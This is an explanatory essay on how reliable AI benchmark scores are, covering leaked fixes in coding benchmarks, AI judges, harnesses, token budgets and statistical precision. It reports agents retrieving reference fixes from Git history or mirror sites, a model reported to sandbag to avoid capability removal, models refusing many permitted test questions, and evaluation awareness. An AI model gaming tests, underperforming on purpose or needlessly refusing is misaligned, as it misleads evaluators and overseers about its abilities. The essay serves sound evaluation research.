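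METR published newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It has added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to estimate, but evaluators will still have to decide which passes to count.

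### Looking up the fix

Some coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects that programmers have already fixed. An agent with internet access can look up the fix. Programmers usually keep a project's code in Git, a system that records every change, so an agent can also find the fix offline if the evaluator leaves the project's later history in the test environment.

Datacurve found this problem in SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's containers included each project's full history and that Claude models had been reading the fixes. Datacurve was promoting its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, but Poolside, a model developer, had the same problem with its own model. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The agent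 had been finding the reference solutions in the Git history.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, measured how often this happens. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Opus found the fix online in 57% of all attempts and in the Git history in 9%.

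Cursor then repeated the test, removing the history until grading and blocking all network access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

Opus would probably have solved most of the tasks without looking up the fixes. If 63% of its passes involved retrieval, these made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%). Its score would have fallen by about 55 points, to 32%, if it could have solved none of them alone, but it fell by only 14.1 points. So it could pass roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieval. Some of the remaining passes may still reflect fixes it remembered from training.

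On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Jain found that Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 under the standard setup but only 6.0 points higher in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared.

Newer models don't always cheat more. GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points on the same benchmark at its highest reported setting, slightly less than GPT-5.4. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a more recent article, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Instructions also affect how often models try to cheat. Cursor's agents tried to hack more often when the company told them to keep working without stopping.

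Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own benchmark, which uses private code. But its model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the findings more credible. The findings may also help explain how models passed so many tasks that OpenAI judged broken, since an agent that copies the original fix also gets the unstated details right.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its Coding Agent Index with DeepSWE in June 2026. It doesn't give a reason in the version history of its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the company made the same replacement in its broader Intelligence Index.

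In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in the coding index with FrontierCode, which grades code changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that older coding benchmarks check whether code works but not whether it is good. The November version has 132 unpublished tasks. Agents can use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if the agent looks up the original solution.

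### Grading by AI models and rubrics

A program can compare two numbers or run software tests, but many tasks have no answer that it can check. In one of METR's newer tasks, for example, models had to design AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. Human grading takes too long for many benchmarks, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge.

The judge receives the task and the response, usually with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). Suppose an agent has to explain why a program loses its settings after a restart. One criterion might be that the agent names the function that should save the settings, and another that it explains why the program never calls that function. These criteria are easier to apply consistently than the question "Is this a good explanation?"

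Artificial Analysis uses a rubric to grade answers to 124 questions about codebases, with about ten criteria per question. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, votes five times on each criterion, and a response must satisfy every criterion to pass.

When a response must meet every criterion to pass, one wrong verdict by the judge can change the result. If the judge correctly recognises that a response meets a criterion 90% of the time, a perfect response to a task with ten criteria has only a 35% chance of passing (0.9¹⁰). If the judge instead votes five times on each criterion, the votes are independent and the majority decides, its accuracy on each criterion rises to 99.1% and the perfect response passes 92% of the time. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the judge repeats, so it can't replace a comparison with human judgement. Artificial Analysis also reworded 127 criteria to get more consistent verdicts.

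### Validating a grader against people

To validate a judge, evaluators can take a random sample of responses and have at least two qualified people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The graders then settle their disagreements, and the evaluators compare the agreed grades with the judge's. Overall agreement can be misleading. If 95% of the responses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything matches the human grades 95% of the time.

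It is more informative to report how often the judge accepts correct responses (s) and how often it accepts wrong ones (f). If a model's true success rate is p, its expected score is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A judge that accepts 95% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones would give a score of 27% to a model that is right 20% of the time, and 86.5% to a model that is right 90% of the time. It would overrate the weak model, underrate the strong one, and shrink the gap between them from 70 to 59.5 points. The evaluator can estimate a model's true rate as p = (q − f)/(s − f), where q is the model's score, s is the share of correct responses the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong responses it accepts. This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

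Whether an answer passes can depend on which AI judge grades it. Ballon and colleagues graded five models' answers to Omni-MATH with two AI judges, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 also got substantially different scores from the two judges, whereas GPT-5's score barely changed. The gap between the judges was largest on the hardest problems, where it reached 12 points for one model.

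Mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. They found that when the dataset wasn't at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, most often because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equivalent. In one problem, the answer key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. These are equal (for n = 3, both give 4), but Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong.

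The 96.4% error rate applies only to the sampled cases where the judges disagreed. If that sample is representative, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's answers in the disputed cases, or 6.7% of the total. GPT-5's overall score hardly changed because the mistakes in its favour roughly balanced those against it. The sample also leaves out cases where both judges made the same mistake, so evaluators should check some of the verdicts on which their judges agree.

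### What evaluators should report

Evaluators should report whether they reviewed transcripts, what the agent could access during the test, and how much the score depends on disputed passes.

Transcripts are hard to review because they are long and a hack may take only one command. *HackBench*, a test for hack detectors in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), contains 169 transcripts with hacks, most of them artificial. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Few teams could read hundreds of such transcripts in full, so evaluators usually need an AI reviewer to narrow the search.

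*SWE-Marathon* (2026) used a judge to help audit 1,300 attempts at very long programming tasks. The judge gave each attempt a suspicion score, from 0 for honest work to at least 0.85 for a submission that deliberately bypassed the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had AI reviewers read every attempt, then checked each reported exploit by hand. It also published eleven borderline cases it had decided not to count, which lets readers disagree with those decisions.

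The AI reviewer needs validation too. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of another benchmark's auditors. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating, and missed one because the relevant script wasn't in the record. With 11 cases, its true detection rate could be from about 60% to 98%. A report should also include the number of honest runs the reviewer flagged, since false alarms lower scores unfairly.

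Another way to test for cheating is to plant opportunities to cheat in the environment and have a program detect whether the agent uses them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* attributes this proposal to Roth and colleagues, who consider inspecting transcripts afterwards unreliable. This makes detection more certain, but it does little to detect shortcuts that the builders didn't foresee.

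Reports should define what counts as reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* counts deliberate attempts to cheat, even if they are blocked or the agent later undoes them. The reward-hacking rate in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes only runs that would otherwise have passed. On the terminal tasks in its index, an agent isn't penalised if it looks for a solution online, finds nothing and then does the work itself. If an agent tries to cheat in 12 of 100 runs but passes by cheating in only 5, the first method gives a rate of 12% and the second gives 5%.

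A description of the environment should state whether the agent could reach the tests, the project's history or the internet, because "sealed" can mean different things. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hid the Git history and blocked five GitHub addresses, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test. Cursor's approach of blocking everything except approved sources is safer, because copies of a fix may exist on sites that nobody thought to block. One of Cursor's agents found hidden tests and a reference fix on a page that mirrored SWE-bench.

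Programmers look things up, so an evaluator who wants to test realistic work may have good reason to allow internet access rather than seal the environment. Reviewers then have to check the transcripts to see whether the agent read a library's documentation or copied the answer. Before release, builders can also run one agent that does nothing and another that is told to cheat, and fix any task that either can pass.

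Evaluators should publish the score with and without disputed passes, and list the runs they disqualified, with reasons. Suppose two models score 70% and 65% on 100 tasks, but reviewers dispute ten of the first model's passes and only one of the second's. Without the disputed passes, the scores are 60% and 64%, so which model ranks higher depends on whether those passes should count.

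## How much does the score depend on how the test is run?

Even when every item is sound and every pass is genuine, a model's score on a benchmark can vary widely. Evaluators choose the prompt, the harness, the company that serves the model and the amount of computation, and each choice can change the result. The differences are usually small on short multiple-choice questions, but on long tasks they can change which of two models scores higher.

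### Prompts and sampling settings

Evaluators run even a simple benchmark such as GPQA Diamond in different ways. Epoch AI compared the software packages evaluators use for it and found that the packages give models different instructions and have different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word.

Epoch then ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the benchmark with several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch repeated a test without changing anything. The experiment provides no evidence that the prompt or the temperature matters for this model. Epoch notes that older models were more sensitive to wording, and that prompts can still make a large difference for agents.

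### The harness

Epoch found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

The Center for AI Safety ran OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro with both Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and OpenAI's own harness, Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2 and 54.7% with Codex, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%. The smaller model therefore trailed by 13 points with Terminus-2 but by less than 3 with Codex, so the choice of harness could change whether a buyer thinks the cheaper model is good enough.

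The harness also affected which company's model scored higher. With Terminus-2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, about 6 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the companies' own figures, GPT-5.4 led by about 4 points (57.7% to 53.4%). Neither comparison is entirely fair, because Terminus-2 seems to suit OpenAI's models badly and each company used its own setup for the figures it published.

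### The company that serves the model

Any company can host an open model and sell access to it, but some do it badly. When Epoch ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through different providers, the model scored about 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst two, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

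Wrong answers account for only part of that gap. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, and others returned empty or incomplete replies. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked the question wrong, a rule it doesn't use for its published leaderboard. The gap therefore shows how inaccurate a score can be when the evaluator doesn't check for errors. Epoch also found that providers served newer models worse than established ones, which is a problem because people most want independent scores just after a release.

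The programming interface can also affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that τ-bench scores differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. To catch such problems, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators first run a small trial, compare the results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

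### The token budget

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of raising this budget for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The team was mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their harness used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary so that the model can keep working. Models could also submit many answers to the same task.

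| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

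The coding benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but all six models stopped improving within it.

Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. Models that were told after each submission whether it was right scored 25.2 points higher with their best answer than with their first, compared with 9.3 points for models that weren't told. As with pass@k, extra guesses help only someone who can recognise the right answer.

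The score also depends on how evaluators divide the tokens among attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single attempt with 5 million tokens answered 41.7% of the questions correctly on average, while at least one of ten attempts with half a million tokens each was correct on 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the figure only from 62.5% to 65.3%, probably because each attempt needs more tokens to make progress.

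OpenAI cites AISI tests of simulated cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, but doesn't say whether this is a relative gain or one in percentage points. For an agent that had completed 10 of 32 steps, a relative gain would bring the total to about 16 steps, while a gain in percentage points would bring it to about 29. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score was a lower bound on what the agents could do.

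A tight token budget affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens. For the strongest models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from the larger budget, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A forecaster who relies on tests with a small fixed budget could underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

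### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for it on the same day. The scores were for the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in which agents play unfamiliar turn-based games and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

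The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what the model can retain. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction in long games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the test setup can affect a score. In the official harness that OpenAI examined in July, a model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on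 the public games, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The 62.7% score can be used to compare Astra with other models that have the same simple interface. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays when it has the memory features OpenAI designed for it.

The two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model thinks before acting. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every level:

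| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. Astra scored higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. Differences of a point or two in the right-hand column mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

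Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Sol's 38.3% is more comparable to the 99.9%, but it comes from the public games, while Astra played games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

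### One harness for all, or the best for each?

ARC Prize prefers a shared harness because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. It also believes a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's makers had evidently solved part of the first game for the model.

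This is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker one against the Provider Adapter, whose memory features are not specific to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that discards this reasoning will underestimate the performance customers get. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its point also applies to other companies' models.

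A shared harness can also favor some models over others. It gives every model the same tools and memory, but these may be much closer to what one company trained its model to use than to what another company trained its model to use. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro may be an example.

The choice of harness depends on whether the aim is to compare models under controlled conditions or to measure what a model can do with strong elicitation. For the second aim, Epoch recommends leading products such as Claude Code, but warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. The Network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and reporting results only on the rest. For GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 60 questions, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

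Evaluators can also run each model with several harnesses chosen in advance. If the same model leads with all of them, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the harness. ARC Prize now reports both Standard and Provider Adapter scores and labels each one.

### Refusals

A model may also fail a question because it refuses to answer. SecureBio, which tests models on biology, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two of its tests. Both did better than a pre-release model on the questions they answered.

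Suppose a model refuses to answer half of the questions and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is 30% if refusals count as wrong answers, and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. The second figure is a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30%, with all the refused questions wrong, to 80%, with all of them right.

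A better solution is to test a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI gave US and UK government testers such a version of GPT-5.5 for their cyber evaluations.

### Deliberate underperformance

A deliberately wrong answer is harder to spot in a transcript than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary mistake. Evaluators use the term "sandbagging" for a model underperforming on purpose, for example to protect some goal of its own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5, an earlier model, sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed.

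Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to do badly. The test context indicated that a high score might lead the developer to block the model's release or remove its knowledge through unlearning. Apollo also ran the tests without this incentive, because lower accuracy with the incentive than without it would suggest sandbagging.

GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag (deliberately underperform) when given an incentive to do so. On two sets of questions, it got every answer right with and without the incentive. On a third, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. But in 52% of the samples with the incentive, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In some, it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. There were no such signs without the incentive, so the incentive itself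 probably made it suspect a test.

The model may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it detected that its answers were being checked. The other 48% of the samples, in which it showed no suspicion, slightly favor the first explanation. Even if all the wrong answers were among them, the model got more than 99% of them right.

However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In a statement about GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Forkast, Apollo said that a fall in voiced awareness could mean either that the model is less aware of being tested or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and said that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

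Evaluation awareness can distort results even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming. A model that recognises a test may work more carefully than it would for a customer, so its score would overstate its performance in ordinary use.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Because so many choices affect a score, a developer could pick the ones that raise its model's score. Epoch AI looked for signs of this on GPQA Diamond by comparing published scores with its own runs for one model from each of eight companies. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%.

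Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Its data rule out large exaggerations for these models, but the test could only have detected gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more. Seven of the companies had published their own figures (for Mistral, Epoch used a third party's), and six of the seven were higher than Epoch's. On average, the seven figures were only 1.1 points higher, which could easily be chance.

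The comparison includes no models from 2026, and GPQA Diamond gives developers fewer choices about how to run it than a test of agents would. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety scored GPT-5.4 three points lower than OpenAI did, even using OpenAI's own harness. It scored Claude Opus 4.6 three points higher than Anthropic did, so independent results aren't always lower.

Published scores can also change. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score.

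### What a report must disclose

OpenAI, the Network, and McFadyen and colleagues have each listed what evaluators should report. Together with the problems above, their lists suggest that someone who wants to reproduce a score needs the following:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Claim and tasks | What the test is meant to show, the version of the benchmark, and any items left out |
| Model | The exact version, provider, interface, temperature and reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on |
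| Harness | The code and its version, the prompts and tools, how it handles memory, and what the agent could access |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns and time, the number of attempts, feedback between attempts, and the cost |
| Tuning | Which settings the evaluator tried, and on which items |
| Grading | The tests, answer key or judge model, how several attempts become one score, and how errors and refusals count |
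| Checks | How the evaluator looked for reward hacking, contamination, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and what it did about confirmed cases |
| Results | The score with its uncertainty, and full logs where security allows |

Anyone repeating a test may need small details about how it was run. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems, so another evaluator would need to know which 23 to leave out. The Center for AI Safety published the computing resources for each task (8 processors and 16 GB of memory) and the time limit of 100 minutes, since a slower computer could make an agent run out of time.

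Evaluators also need to report how they ran each test, because a general policy may not describe it. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, for example, but every Astra run in its results cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize does publish the configuration of each model and replays of the games, so outsiders can check individual moves.

A second evaluator who follows all these details still won't get exactly the same score. The Network notes that responses vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how providers group requests. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside it can rerun the test, although others could still regrade the original responses if they had full logs.

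## Can the benchmark tell strong models apart?

If one model scores 91% on a benchmark and another 88%, the gap may be due to chance, even if every item is sound and the evaluator tested both models the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that developers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether the lead is statistically significant. The number and difficulty of a benchmark's items mainly determine whether evaluators can tell two strong models apart.

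### How many items a comparison needs

For a model that passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 90% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85.8% to 94.2%. The gap between two such models is less certain, because both scores could be off. Its standard error is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points, so a lead has to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant.

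The earlier formula for sample size shows how many items an evaluator needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap when both models score near 90%:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.03² ≈ 1,570

This assumes that each model answers its own random sample of items. With only 198 items each, an evaluator would detect the gap about 17% of the time.

Evaluators need far fewer items if both models answer the same ones, because they can then compare the models item by item. Suppose only the first model is right on 5% of the items and only the second is right on 2%. The gap is 3 points, and the models disagree on 7% of the items. On any one item the difference in score is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.07 − 0.03², so:

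n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600

The number of items this paired comparison saves depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagreed on 15% of the items, the evaluator would need about 1,300 items. A paired comparison requires the results for each item, so a reader who has only two published percentages has to use the less sensitive method. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired difference and its standard error along with the scores.

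### Related items and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller's remedy is to add a term for items in the same group, or cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster. If a model tends to pass or fail related items together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Miller found, using results from Anthropic's models, that the clustered standard error for DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones (9,622/3.05²). The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the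 same 250 mathematics questions in several languages.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Evaluators can reduce this variation by running each item K times and averaging the results:

variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

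B is the variance of the model's success rate from one item to another, and W is the average variance of its answers to the same item. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A second run cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because more runs on the same items don't reduce B. An evaluator who treats ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 independent results will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

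Miller estimates that running each model ten times instead of once would reduce the smallest gap between two models that evaluators can reliably detect on 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His calculation seems to contain a mistake. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates, which makes the variance of their difference 1/12, but he uses 1/9. With 1/12, the ten runs would reduce the detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The same correction lowers his recommended minimum size for a new benchmark from about 1,000 questions to about 730.

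Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness between runs and takes less compute than repeating them, but it can increase the variance between items. A model that got a true/false question right 60% of the time will now get it right every time, and it will always miss one it got right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This is as large as the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

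Many evaluators probably understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of error of 4 points should be about 7 to 10 points.

### These questions, or all questions like them?

The right margin also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the items of the same kind that could have been included.

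Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 178 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 89.9%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 4 points either way, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 198 questions of the same type. A company checking whether a new model still passes the company's 200 routine tests needs only benchmark accuracy. A developer who says its model is better at science is making a claim about generalized accuracy. If that claim goes well beyond GPQA's type of question, it needs further evidence.

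Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields. The simplest version uses the same item response formula as Desai and colleagues, but treats item difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results. Generalized accuracy is the chance of a correct answer averaged over the whole curve, instead of over just the items in the benchmark.

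NIST's *New Report* summarizes work that applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. It reports that the usual formula gave much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula was valid, but running each item several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The point estimates were similar in all cases. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model can beat another on a test without being shown to be better at such questions in general.

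The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on its extra assumptions, such as the shape of the curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and the checks can expose problems with the items. On GPQA Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

The method also separates variance between questions from variance between repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about a table of penguins and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Performance varied more between questions on the penguin task, while the models were less consistent across repeated runs on the logic task. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain more from new questions on the penguin task and from repeated runs on the logic task.

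### Why a benchmark works only in a certain range

Adding items doesn't help much if they are all too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design, measures the information an item provides about a model's ability as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting the item right. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. It falls to 0.09 when p is 90% and to about 0.01 when p is 99%, so about 25 items at 99% provide as much information as one item at 50%.

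As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks, but the gaps between models shrink faster. On 198 items, the standard error is 3.6 points at a score of 50% and only 1 point at 98%. Under the item response formula, an improvement in ability that raises a score from 50% to 62% would raise a score of 98% only to 98.8%. The first gain is more than three times the standard error, and the second is less than one standard error.

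Benchmark builders have to choose between range and precision. If they write 200 items of about equal difficulty, they can measure small differences between models at that level but will learn little about much weaker or stronger ones. If they spread the difficulty widely, the benchmark will be useful for longer, but only some of its items will separate any two models. For instance, if all the leading models solve 150 of the 200 items every time and never solve another 20, only the remaining 30 can help evaluators tell those models apart.

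In adaptive testing, software picks each new item to match its current estimate of the model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab cites work by Truong and colleagues in which decisions based on 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark were about as accurate as those based on the full benchmarks. The method needs estimates of each item's difficulty, which come from models tested earlier. It also can't extend a benchmark's range, because the software soon runs out of items that a very strong model might fail.

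### A test for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if evaluators can't statistically separate the top models and those models score close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again.

They measured how tightly the top five scores cluster on 60 text benchmarks. With s₁ and s₅ as the highest and fifth-highest scores, their index is:

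S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(s₁ − s₅)

S is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation (S of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To prevent a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items and the top five scores run from 92% down to 88%. Treated as 20 items, it has an index of about 0.84, which counts as high. With all 400, the index is about 0.03, which counts as low. When the team used the actual sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for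 counting how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that keeping a benchmark private doesn't help prevent saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error.

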